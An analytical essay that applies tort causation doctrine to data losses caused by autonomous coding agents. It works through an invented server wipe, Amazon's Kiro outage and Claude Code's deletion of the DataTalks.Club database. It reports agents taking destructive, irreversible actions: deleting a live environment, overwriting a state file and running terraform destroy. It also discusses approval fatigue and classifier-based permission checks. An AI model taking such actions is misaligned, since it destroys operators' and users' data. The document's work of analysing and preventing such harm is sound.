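# Apportioning causal responsibility between human operators and autonomous coding agents

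## Agents, permissions and the tests of causation

A coding agent is a language model working in a software loop, in which it plans a task, runs commands and calls outside services until the task is complete. Programmers use coding agents to write and test software and to maintain the servers and databases it needs. This work requires access, which a person or firm must grant. When an agent runs a command that destroys data, the loss can therefore be attributed either to the agent's command or to the human who gave the software the power to run it. The parties who offer these explanations often have money or reputation at stake, and they tend to present their own as complete.

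Under Anglo-American law, a human operator and a coding agent can both be causes of the same loss. Courts decide what contributed to a loss separately from who should pay for it. The tests they use come mostly from tort law, which allows victims of civil wrongs to claim compensation. Judges and scholars developed these tests using cases about house fires, trains and polluted streams. Most of the tests can be applied to software without much difficulty, once it is clear what an agent does and what "giving it permission" can mean.

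### How a coding agent acts

Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes the agent as a loop that combines a model with tools, memory and feedback from its environment. The harness is the software around the model that manages the tools, prompts and control flow, and it usually determines which actions need a human's approval.

A session begins when the operator, the person or firm that sets the task and supplies the access, types in a request, such as finding out why a program fails its tests. The harness sends the request to the model with a description of the available tools, such as reading a file or running a command. The model produces text. If the text contains a tool call (a request, in a fixed format, to use one of the tools), the harness checks the call against its permission rules and then runs it, blocks it or refers it to a human. The harness adds the result, perhaps a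 list of files or an error message, to the session record and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies without a tool call. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, documents the same cycle for that agent. Its *How Claude Code works* describes a task as moving through gathering context, taking action and verifying results, with these phases blending together.

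The model only produces text. A command that erases a disk takes effect because the harness passes it to an operating system or a remote service, and that system accepts the credentials sent with it. Results also feed into the next step, so after a "permission denied" message, the model may produce a tool call that tries another route to the same end without further human input.

### What counts as permission

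A permission grant is any human act or setting that lets an agent take an action. Some grants are so ordinary that the people who make them may not think of them as decisions.

The simplest kind of permission is a standing credential, such as a password, key or access token stored in a file or in the computer's settings, where the agent's commands can use it. It stays valid until someone withdraws it, whatever the task. An inherited role is less visible. An agent that an engineer starts from their own terminal normally runs under the engineer's identity, so it can do everything the engineer can do, including things the engineer has never done and does not remember being able to do. An approval prompt instead covers a single action, which the harness holds until a human accepts or refuses it. An auto-approve setting lets the operator accept a whole class of actions in advance.

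A written instruction such as "clean up the old files, but leave the customer data alone" both grants a permission and limits it, but only as text that the model takes into account. If the agent's credential allows deletion, the server will carry out the agent's request to delete customer data even though the instruction forbade it. An operator can therefore forbid an action in writing while granting the technical permission to perform it, and both facts will matter in a later dispute.

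Approval prompts are strong evidence that a human authorised an action only if the human reads them. Claude Code originally asked by default before it ran commands or changed files, and Anthropic concedes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, or by setting a flag that switches off all prompts. The company later added an "auto mode", in which a classifier (a second automated check) screens each tool call and interrupts only when an action looks destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. In August 2026 it made this mode the default on most of its subscription plans because, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve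 97% of permission prompts.

A high approval rate might only mean that most commands are harmless, but Anthropic's study also measured how often people caught the dangerous ones. According to Hyrax, a software blog that summarised the results, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. These numbers come from the firm that sells the product, and a tester in a study has less to lose than an engineer whose own database is at risk. Even so, they make it hard to treat a click on "approve" as proof that a person weighed the action and chose it.

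### Who can answer for the loss

Several parties may contribute to the same deletion. The operator set the task and supplied the access. The model and the agent harness may come from two separate developers or, as with Claude Code, from one. An infrastructure provider runs the cloud server or database where the command took effect, and its engineers chose whether a deletion needs a second confirmation and how long backups survive. The victim may be a third party, such as a customer whose records were deleted, or the operator itself. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, treats this difference as important because people who choose to use an AI system have some control over the risk, while people who are merely exposed to it have very little.

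The agent is missing from this list of possible defendants. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, point out that no legal system recognises an AI system as a legal person. It therefore cannot owe a duty or be held liable. A company can be sued because the law treats companies as persons. Some scholars have proposed a similar status for software, but a defendant with no assets would be of little use to a victim unless some person or firm covered the damages. For now, "the agent caused it" is a statement about mechanism, much like "the brakes failed", which may be true but leaves open whether the driver, the garage or the manufacturer is liable.

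Much of the confusion comes from the word "responsible", which Porter and colleagues divide into four senses, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Someone is causally responsible for an event if they are a cause of it, even a minor one. Role-responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that go with a position, such as an administrator's duty to look after passwords. Legal responsibility is liability to a legal sanction. Moral responsibility concerns whether the event reflects on someone as its author and whether others may fairly blame them for it. Under this scheme, an agent can be a cause and have tasks, but it has no duties and bears no legal or moral responsibility. The claim about moral responsibility rests on philosophical argument. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems are not voluntary actors, since they cannot choose not to act as they do, while other philosophers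 appeal to a lack of consciousness or understanding.

A person can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure may cause a patient's death and yet deserve little blame. Halpern (2018) uses this example in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* to show that blame depends on what a person knew, whereas causation does not. He adds that a lawyer would ask what the doctor should have known. An operator who had no idea that a token carried the power to delete a database is in much the same position as the doctor. A person can also be legally responsible for harm they did nothing to cause. The law sometimes holds owners liable for what their animals or machines do, and employers usually have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work.

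### Factual cause

An invented case shows how the tests work. Dana, an engineer at a small software company, wants a coding agent to clear old builds off a test server. Dana's account cannot delete files there, so Dana borrows an administrator password from a colleague, Omar, and saves it where the agent can use it. Dana also turns on auto-approve. The agent logs in, and the model misreads the folder layout and issues a command that wipes the whole server, including three weeks of a client's measurements. There is no backup, and the client sues.

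A court would begin with factual cause, meaning whether some conduct contributed to the harm. The usual statement of the rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Courts often follow it but need not. Section 26 contains the but-for test, under which conduct is a factual cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact*, a teaching text, reprints the wording. In Dana's case, the server would have refused the command without the borrowed password, and the measurements would have survived. They would also have survived if Omar had been unwilling to lend the password, or if the model had not made its mistake about the folders. Each of the three is therefore a factual cause. The loss needed both the agent and the permission, so the question of which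 one caused it has no answer.

The test is harder to apply to the auto-approve setting. The setting caused the loss only if Dana would have noticed the dangerous command and refused it with prompts switched on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* illustrates this difficulty with a tugboat from which someone has carelessly removed the life preserver. A crewman falls overboard and drowns, but it is unclear whether anybody would have thought to throw the preserver or whether it would have reached him in time. A missing approval prompt raises the same uncertainty. In civil cases the claimant normally has to show that the harm would more likely than not have been avoided. If people catch fewer than one dangerous command in seven, as in Anthropic's study, the average prompt falls far short of that standard. A defendant could therefore have been careless in switching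 the prompts off without causing the loss by doing so. Evidence about how Dana handled earlier prompts might change the answer.

It is also uncertain what should replace the conduct that the but-for test removes. Without Omar's password, Dana might have asked Omar to do the job by hand, or might have borrowed somebody else's password. The test gives a definite result only when everyone assumes the same alternative. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, narrows the choice by insisting that the inquiry concern the wrongful aspect of the conduct. Here that aspect is probably giving the agent full administrator rights for a small clean-up, since letting an agent work on a test server is not careless in itself. The proper comparison is therefore with a case in which Dana supplied a password that worked only for the folder of old builds. The wipe would then have failed, so the excess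 access was a factual cause.

The but-for test fails when the harm would have happened even if one of its causes had been absent, which lawyers and philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose that a faulty maintenance script belonging to the hosting company wiped the server at the same instant as the agent. Either one alone would have destroyed the measurements, so neither was necessary, and on a strict reading of the test neither was a cause, which is absurd. Wright discusses American cases that raised this problem, including two in which separate fires merged and burned down a house, and one from 1902 in which two noisy motorcycles passed a wagon at the same moment and startled the horse. Section 27 of the *Restatement* has a special rule for such cases. If each of several acts would have been a factual cause in the absence of the others, each counts as a factual cause.

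Timing matters here. If the maintenance script had been due to run an hour later, the measurements would have been lost by the evening anyway, but courts would still treat the agent's command as the cause and the script as having come too late. They reason the same way when a second fire reaches a house that has already burned down.

Section 27 does not obviously cover cases in which no single contribution is necessary or sufficient for the harm. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York decision of 1904, twenty-six mill owners each discharged a small amount of sewage into a creek. No mill's share would have done any harm alone, and removing any one share would have changed nothing, but together they made the plaintiff's land useless. A modern equivalent would be dozens of agents that each send a modest number of requests to a server and together make it collapse.

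The NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") covers all these situations with a single rule. Hart and his fellow jurist Tony Honoré proposed the underlying idea in 1959, and Wright (1985) developed it into a general test in *Causation in Tort Law*, then elaborated it in 1988. The philosopher Mackie (1965) had meanwhile reached a similar idea by considering what fire experts mean when they blame a short-circuit for a house fire. They mean that the short-circuit completed a group of conditions that together were enough to cause the fire, not that a short-circuit always burns a house down or that nothing else could have.

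Under the NESS test, as Halpern formalizes it, an event A is a cause of B if some set S of events that actually occurred includes A and is sufficient for B, but S without A is not sufficient. For the wiped server, S might consist of the stored administrator password, the auto-approve setting, the model's erroneous command and the absence of a backup, against a background of working computers. Without the password, the remaining conditions are not sufficient, so the password was a cause. If the hosting company's script runs at the same instant, it belongs to a second sufficient set that does not involve the agent, so the script and the agent's command are both causes. In the creek example, each mill's sewage is a cause because some set combines it with just enough of the other mills' discharge to foul the water. Where only one sufficient set exists, the NESS test gives the same result as the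 but-for test.

Porter and colleagues recommend the NESS test for tracing the causes of accidents that involve AI, although Halpern objects that it never defines "sufficient". Courts still mostly use the older but-for test. Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court of Massachusetts adopted it as the standard for most cases, including those with several alleged causes. The court also accepted the *Restatement*'s reasons for dropping an earlier alternative, under which conduct was a cause if it was a "substantial factor" in the harm. That phrase fit the case of the two fires but explained nothing. The choice of test will make no difference for most agent incidents, because the faulty command and the access behind it were both necessary. It matters when someone argues that the data would have been lost anyway.

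### Scope of liability

Factual causation alone includes far too many causes. Dana's loss would not have happened without the model's training, but it also would not have happened without the electricity supply or Omar's birth. The law narrows the list at a second stage, which most judges still call "proximate cause" and the *Restatement* calls "scope of liability". The newer name is better because the question is how far responsibility should extend among things that were all causes, and the legally relevant cause is not always the closest in time. Wright cites a study in which almost a quarter of the people interviewed thought "proximate cause" meant an approximate cause, an estimated cause or something else they had made up.

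Section 29 of the *Restatement*, quoted in Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, limits liability to harms that result from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". Applying it means asking what risk made the conduct careless and whether the harm resulted from that risk. Leaving an administrator password within reach of an agent is careless because the agent might delete or alter the wrong thing, and the client's loss is that kind of harm. If the sudden activity had instead overheated a defective power supply and burned down the building, the borrowed password would still be a but-for cause of the fire. But Dana's company would have a good defence, because the risk of fire is not what makes sharing a password careless.

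Many courts put the same point in terms of foreseeability. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Garcia v. Colorado Cab Company, LLC* (2023) is a useful statement of the law because the defendant company did not itself do the harm. A passenger in a Denver taxi attacked the driver, and Jose Garcia, who had been waiting for a cab, came to help. The passenger beat Garcia, took the wheel and ran him over. Garcia sued the taxi company for not installing a partition between the seats or an interior camera, and a jury awarded him $1,605,000. An appeals court threw out the part of the claim covering injuries from the cab, because it thought nobody could have been expected to foresee that someone would steal the vehicle and use it as a weapon. The state's supreme court restored the verdict. The justices held that a defendant need not foresee the exact nature of the injury or precisely how it happens, only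 that some injury is likely to result in some manner. They also held that such questions are usually for the jury.

This bears on a common argument when agents do damage, that nobody could have predicted what the model would do. Herbosch thinks tort law needs adjustment rather than replacement, though he notes that many scholars believe the opacity and unpredictability of AI put it beyond the existing rules on causation. He compares the problem to medical malpractice, where courts have long had to decide cases without knowing how a patient would have fared under better treatment. The Colorado decision supports him, at least on foreseeability. Anyone can foresee that software with the power to delete everything may delete too much, even though nobody could have guessed the particular command that wiped Dana's server.

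A superseding cause is a later act or event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability even though the earlier wrong contributed to the harm. Section 34 of the *Restatement* has no separate test for it. When an independent act or a force of nature also contributes, the earlier actor is liable only for harms within the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Omar might argue that Dana's decision to give the password to an agent was the real cause. But someone who lends an administrator password can expect the borrower to use it with the tools that engineers now have. A developer might make the same argument about Dana's choice to turn on auto-approve, but could be told in reply that the developer built that setting.

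The traditional doctrine makes it difficult to treat an agent's own command as a superseding cause, which would release the human who granted the access. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later human act breaks the causal chain only if the person acted voluntarily, independently of any motive the defendant supplied, with serious culpability (usually intent) and as a responsible agent. Software carrying out the operator's task hardly fits that description. However, the older definition, which Justia's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* quotes from a California case, covers the act of a third person "or other force", so a defendant could compare the agent's command to a freak accident. That comparison becomes less convincing as more deletions by agents are reported.

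Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, argue that the *Restatement* misdescribes the law on intervening acts. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it "combines with or permits the improper conduct" of someone else. Read with section 34, this would treat anyone who carelessly makes a wrong possible as an ordinary defendant. The two scholars argue that courts have often refused to go that far, dismissing claims against a person who co-signed a car loan for a reckless driver and against a fertiliser maker whose product went into a terrorist's bomb. The word "permits" easily covers password-sharing. But the cases that Goldberg and Zipursky rely on all involve a second human wrongdoer, and an agent that misreads a folder commits no wrong in the legal sense. Their objection is therefore strongest where a human attacker has taken over the agent, and much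 weaker where an operator set it going with too much power.

### Dividing the loss and explaining it

Under comparative fault, a court that finds more than one party at fault can divide the damages by percentage. The jury assigns a share to each party whose wrongful conduct caused the harm, including the victim. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, a victim whose own carelessness had played any part recovered nothing. In the Denver case, the jury assigned 55% to the passenger who drove the cab at Garcia and 45% to the company that had left out the protective equipment, a large share for a firm whose only wrong was an omission.

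Suppose the client's measurements were worth $100,000. A jury might assign 60% of the fault to Dana's employer, 25% to the maker of the harness for a badly designed auto-approve setting, and 15% to the client for keeping its only copy on a test server. The client would then recover $85,000. The agent gets no share because it cannot pay damages, and its actions count only through the conduct of the firms that built and deployed it. Juries have no formula for these figures. They consider how badly each party behaved and how strongly that behaviour was connected to the harm. In a real dispute over lost data, the parties' contracts might already settle much of this. A court might also regard the loss as purely financial, in which case the sections quoted here would apply only by analogy, because they come from a volume on physical and emotional harm.

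Investigators look for causes for another reason, to prevent a repetition. Halpern describes a crash that kills a drunk eighteen-year-old. Most people would say drinking caused it, but a road engineer would look at the sharp bend and a politician at the legal drinking age, and each might be right about what to change. An investigator examining Dana's server would ask why engineers had to share passwords for routine work, why the server had no backup and why one command could erase all of it. Some of those conditions may be nobody's fault, and a court would set them aside and ask whether the defendant's wrongful conduct contributed to the claimant's loss.

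Companies usually write public accounts of incidents both for readers who want to know what will be fixed and for readers who want to know who is to blame. A phrase such as "the cause was a misconfigured role" can accurately indicate what the engineers will fix while also assigning blame. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* traces much of the disagreement in this field to the use of causal words for both purposes. Judges have limited patience with this disagreement. In *Holmgren v. State Farm* (1992), a drunk driver had run a stop sign and hit another car, and the driver's insurer refused to admit that running the stop sign had caused the collision. Its lawyers argued that the cause might have been the drinking, the speed or inattention, and that nobody really knew. The appeals court complimented the insurer on its philosophical sophistication but rejected the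 argument.

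## Amazon's Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer in part of mainland China. The service shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, what they are spending. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused the interruption by deleting the system it was working on. Amazon and the newspaper agree on most of the facts, but Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI.

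### Two accounts of one outage

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. According to that report, AWS engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings on which the service ran. The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of their user and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would. One senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

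Amazon replied on its news site in February 2026 that the interruption came from user error, specifically a misconfigured role. In AWS, a role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The company argued that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action. It had told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. Amazon also told the trade publication CRN that users configure which actions Kiro may take, and that Kiro asks for authorisation first by default (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*).

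In both accounts, Kiro was in use at the time and an engineer had broad access. Amazon did not address in its published reply whether Kiro chose the deletion. The accounts differ mainly in tone about the size of the event. Amazon called it brief and extremely limited, and said it affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. The outage could have lasted 13 hours and still been small, because it affected a cost-reporting tool in a single region.

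The accounts disagree more sharply about a second incident. Several Amazon employees told the Financial Times that another recent outage involved Amazon Q Developer, a different AI coding tool. Amazon first answered that this incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which seems to concede that something happened. Its published reply then called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both answers could be true if the failure hit an internal system or a part of Amazon outside AWS. Amazon's statement to The Decoder also mentioned safeguards that followed "these events", while the published version refers to only one event. Both sides accept that the Cost Explorer outage happened, but the claim of a second incident comes from anonymous employees, and Amazon's denial of it is ambiguous.

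### Three causes of the same deletion

The misconfigured role easily passes the but-for test. If the engineer's permissions had not covered deleting the environment, AWS's systems would have refused the command and Cost Explorer would have kept running. If the Financial Times's account is correct, Kiro's command to delete the environment also passes. If the agent had repaired the environment in place or stopped to ask, the excess permissions would have done no harm.

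The missing second approval is a less certain cause, because it was one only if a reviewer would have read the plan and refused it. A colleague who saw a request to delete a live service's environment would have had good reason to object, and reviewing one change is easier than answering the fiftieth prompt of a session. But a reviewer who saw only a request to fix a fault, or who trusted the engineer to have checked, might have approved it.

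All three can therefore be factual causes of the outage. The NESS test gives the same answer, since they belong to a single sufficient set. Evidence that the role was a cause supports the "user error" half of Amazon's claim but not the "not AI" half. To support the "not AI" half, Amazon would need to show that the outage would have happened whatever Kiro had done. Evidence about the role doesn't show this, because a role does not delete anything by itself.

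It is also unclear who the "user" was. The engineer who ran Kiro may not have configured the role, in which case the engineer inherited somebody else's mistake. The rule that let engineers change a live system alone was presumably a management decision. Amazon says Kiro asks for approval by default, so either the engineer approved the deletion or someone had switched the request off, and Amazon has not said which. If the engineer did approve it, that approval was a cause of the outage even if the engineer barely read the request.

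### The choice of comparison

People who agree on these facts can still disagree about the cause of the outage because they compare it with different alternatives. Schaffer (2011), in *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, argues that the law already relies on such comparisons without stating them. In the theory, as Weber and De Bal (2015) summarise it in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*, a full causal claim takes the form "c rather than c\* causes e rather than e\*", where c is what happened, c\* is a specific alternative, e is the actual result and e\* is a different result. The claim is typically true if e\* would have happened had c\* happened.

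Their example is a lifeguard who naps on duty while a boy drowns. Napping rather than paying attention caused the drowning, but napping rather than smoking a cigarette did not, since the boy would have drowned either way. "The nap caused the drowning" is ambiguous because it leaves out the comparison, although most people silently supply the right one. In the Kiro case, at least three comparisons are reasonable.

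| Alternative to what happened | What stays the same | What caused the outage, if the alternative would have avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro with a narrower role | The agent and the task | The excess permissions |
| A cautious engineer with the same role | The permissions and the task | Leaving the decision to Kiro |
| A different agent with the same role | The permissions and the task | Something particular to Kiro |

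Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, uses an example adapted from Hart and Honoré to show how two such answers can both be right. A man has a stomach ache. His wife, who wants to know why he is in pain tonight and not on other nights, blames the parsnips he ate at dinner. His doctor, who wants to know why he is in pain when other men eat parsnips safely, blames an ulcer. Similarly, an administrator who asks why AWS's systems accepted this deletion will point to the role. A colleague who asks why this task ended in a deletion, when people with broad roles usually avoid one, will point to the agent.

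A court must choose which comparison to use. Schaffer would have it ask whether the claimant would have fared better if the defendant had acted lawfully. Broadbent replies that there is often more than one lawful course, so a party could pick whichever suits its case. He therefore allows the comparison to specify only that the defendant meets its duty, not a particular way of meeting it that the law does not require. On his account, the choice of comparison is a question of law, and whether the breach made a difference is a question of fact. Wright, by contrast, treats the whole causal inquiry as factual.

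Broadbent applies the rule to *The Empire Jamaica*, a case in which a ship's owners hired an unlicensed pilot. He fell asleep on duty and the ship crashed. Hiring him was a breach of duty, but the court held that it did not cause the damage, because he was generally competent and a licence would not have kept him awake.

The same reasoning could undercut Amazon's explanation. If the engineer's job included rebuilding environments, a correctly configured role would also have allowed the deletion. The misconfiguration would then be like the missing licence, a real fault that made no difference. Amazon's explanation holds only if a correct role would have blocked the command. That is plausible, but the company did not say in its statements what the role should have permitted.

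### Would any developer tool have done it?

When Amazon argues that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool", it may mean only that any tool or person with this role could have deleted the environment. That is true, but it only confirms that the role was a cause. Amazon's conclusion depends on the stronger claim that a script or a person with the same role and task would probably have deleted the environment too. If that were true, using Kiro would have made little difference, and it would be fair to call the agent's presence a coincidence.

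AWS's history gives the stronger claim some support. *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (King, 2017) reports that a typo took down much of the company's cloud storage in Northern Virginia in 2017. ThinkReliability's *The $150 Million Human Error?* quotes AWS's explanation that someone had entered part of a command incorrectly and removed more servers than intended. Estimates of the cost exceeded $150 million. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* recalls a 15-hour outage in October 2025 that disrupted Snapchat and Venmo, which Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software. People and ordinary software have done far more damage to AWS than Kiro did. But mistyping a command is a different kind of mistake from planning to delete a live environment, which few engineers would knowingly do to fix a fault.

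The claim depends on probabilities, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that engineers with this role would delete a live environment in 100 of 10,000 tasks like this one, and that Kiro would do so in 400. Even if Kiro failed on every task where the engineers would have failed, at least 300 of its 400 deletions would not have happened with an engineer in charge. Any given deletion by Kiro would therefore be more likely than not to result from using the agent. If the engineers' figure were 300 instead, that minimum would fall to 100 and Amazon's argument would be much more convincing, though the agent might still be failing on tasks that people handle well.

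Amazon told the Financial Times that it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is the right comparison, but Amazon gave no figures. Outside evidence is indirect. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a CodeRabbit analysis of 470 proposed changes to open-source software, in which changes written by AI had about 1.7 times as many issues as those written by people. The figure concerns flaws in code rather than commands on live systems, and CodeRabbit sells code review. Re-running Kiro many times from the same starting point would be a more direct measure of its tendency to delete.

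AWS's own advice to customers also gives reasons to expect an agent to act differently from a developer with the same permissions. In guidance of April 2026 that names Kiro among its examples, AWS explains that a developer's administrator role includes broad permission to delete because the developer exercises judgment about what to delete and when. An agent with the same role works "at machine speed without human judgment", and might mistake production data (the data a live service uses) for temporary files. AWS has also warned that the same prompt can produce a compliant response on one request and a violation on the next. This advice is hard to reconcile with the claim that the tool was irrelevant. However, it is a general warning, written after the outage, and does not show what Kiro did in December.

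### The best case for Amazon

The same guidance contains the strongest argument for blaming the role. AWS tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, and to set those permissions according to how much damage they could accept. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* argues that written instructions cannot reliably restrain a model, so the limit has to be outside the agent, in rules that the infrastructure applies the same way every time.

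An operator can configure the system to refuse deletions without knowing which commands a model will produce. A narrower role would also have protected Cost Explorer against a typo, a faulty script or an intruder. If the purpose of naming a cause is to prevent a repetition, the broad role is probably the best cause to name. Responsibility also tends to fall on whoever has control, and an engineer who lends an agent their own permissions has reason to check what those permissions include. Amazon can fairly object to a headline that suggests the software escaped its limits, since nothing in the published accounts indicates that Kiro bypassed an access control.

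This is a good argument about who should have prevented the outage. It does not show that the agent made no difference, since limiting an agent's access only makes sense if its commands can do harm.

### What the later safeguards prove

After the outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder comments that the timing is hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem was simply user error. But a company that sincerely blamed its users would also want a second person to check their work. Amazon describes the rule as applying to production access in general, not specifically to access by agents.

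The new rule shows that peer review was feasible and that Amazon expected it to reduce the risk. This makes the missing approval a more plausible cause. But it does not prove that a reviewer would have stopped this deletion, or that working without one had been careless. In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars using later safety measures to prove negligence or a product defect, partly because firms might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. Courts may admit evidence of such measures for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it.

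Amazon's incident review methods also discourage stopping at "user error". AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* describes an internal review in which staff keep asking why an incident happened until they reach its underlying causes. If they find human error, they should ask why it was possible, because the answer may reveal a missing check. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* calls it a bad practice to identify only human error without adding training or automation to prevent it. The training and peer review suggest that Amazon followed this advice internally, even though its public explanation stopped at user error.

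Surfing Complexity's *Why I don't like "Correction of Error"* (2025), a blog post on software failures, makes the deeper criticism that reviewers who look for errors can miss unexpected interactions between parts of a system, because an interaction is not an error. The Kiro outage may be an example. Engineers often delete and rebuild test environments, and a broad role may cause no trouble for years while careful people hold it, but the combination was dangerous.

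### Operator, developer and seller

Amazon employed the engineer, built the agent and ran the cloud service that the agent damaged. It also sells Kiro by subscription. In most disputes over an agent, by contrast, the operator and the developer are different firms, and each has a reason to produce evidence against the other. According to Engadget, Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use among employees and was tracking adoption. An engineer under such a target chooses the tool somewhat less freely than an outside customer would.

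Which explanation was true might matter little to an injured customer, since Amazon could be liable either way. The distinction matters more commercially, because attributing the outage to "user error" protects the reputation of a product Amazon sells, and blaming the agent could discourage buyers. This incentive does not make Amazon's account false, and the anonymous employees may have motives of their own. However, no independent operator or developer holds records that could be used to test Amazon's account.

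A similar dispute followed outages of Amazon's shopping site in early 2026. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes several serious failures in a single week of March, including a six-hour outage that blocked checkout. An internal document for a meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. The Financial Times, which saw both versions according to Fortune (2026), reported that the reference was removed before the meeting. The reference may have been removed because the draft was careless or because the finding was unwelcome.

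Amazon responded on 11 March that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It added that AWS was not involved and that reports of new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools were false. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that let a user error spread too far. It has a better case for stressing the human's role here than in the Kiro outage, because the tool gave advice and a person decided to act on it. But if the engineer would not have made the mistake without the advice, the tool's output was a but-for cause, as were the outdated wiki and the engineer's trust in the advice.

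### The records that would settle it

The most useful document would be Amazon's internal review of the December outage. AWS recommends that such reviews contain a timeline starting from the first trigger, an analysis of causes and a list of corrective actions. Kiro's session record would show what the engineer asked for, what the agent proposed and whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon's emphasis on the user would be much better justified if the engineer approved a clear request to delete a live environment, and much less so if the engineer asked for a small repair and Kiro deleted the environment without asking again.

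Access logs might be less conclusive, because an agent that uses an engineer's credentials can appear in them as the engineer. AWS now offers connections that automatically label an agent's requests, but an agent that runs commands directly can bypass this. The role's settings before and after the repair would show whether a correct configuration would have blocked the deletion. To test the claim about "any developer tool", Amazon would also have to disclose how often people and scripts with similar roles had made comparable changes, and how often those changes had destroyed a live system.

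## The DataTalks.Club deletion

Amazon published its conclusion about the Kiro outage but few of its records. Alexey Grigorev disclosed more after Claude Code deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, a community he founded that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. He was operating the agent that night, and about a week later he published a detailed timeline and took the blame. The case also raises the difficult question of whether a missing approval prompt can cause a loss if the operator would have approved the command without reading it.

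### How the platform disappeared

Terraform, which Claude Code was using, creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Engineers write configuration files that list the servers, networks and databases they want. Terraform builds these resources and records them in a state file. Its `plan` command compares the configuration with the state file and lists the changes needed, `apply` makes those changes, and `destroy` removes everything recorded in the state file. If the state file is missing, Terraform has no record that anything exists, so it plans to build everything again.

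On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was moving a second website to AWS, as he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. Claude Code advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he put both under one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore planned about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six, according to Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. The agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, so it began applying the plan while he was still puzzling over the number. By the time he stopped it, it had created some duplicates.

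Grigorev told the agent to identify the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile he copied an archive of the old Terraform folder, including its state file, from the other computer and pointed the agent to it so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. He did not notice when the agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, replacing the new state file with the one that described the live platform. The agent then proposed to stop deleting resources one by one and run `terraform destroy`, which it called "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev let it go ahead. The command would have removed only the duplicates if the new state file had still been in place, but with the old one it removed the live platform's database, network and servers.

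The database held 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. The automated snapshots that Grigorev had counted on as backups were deleted too. Around midnight he upgraded his AWS support contract, which added about 10% to his bill. Support staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his own account, and AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Students had no access for a day, but all their records were recovered.

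Other operators may not be able to recover their data. Grigorev attributes his recovery to AWS keeping copies of backups after customers delete them. In a Hacker News discussion, *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), a former AWS employee wrote that staff could almost never recover deleted customer data. The commenter suspected that AWS had instead taken a final snapshot by default when it deleted the database.

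### Who decided what

Grigorev made most of the early decisions, while the agent was responsible for the step that exposed the live platform.

| Step | Whose decision | Likely result of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Putting both sites under one setup | Grigorev's, against the agent's advice | Commands for the new site could not have reached the platform |
| Leaving the state file on the old computer | Grigorev's oversight | A short, correct plan and no duplicates |
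| Skipping permission prompts | Grigorev's | He would probably have refused the first plan |
| Applying the first plan | Joint: the agent ran it, and Grigorev had delegated the review | No clean-up |
| Handing over the archive during the clean-up | Grigorev's | The old state file would have stayed out of reach |
| Unpacking it over the new state file | The agent's | `destroy` would have removed only duplicates |
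| Running `terraform destroy` | Joint: the agent proposed it, and Grigorev let it run | A slower clean-up |
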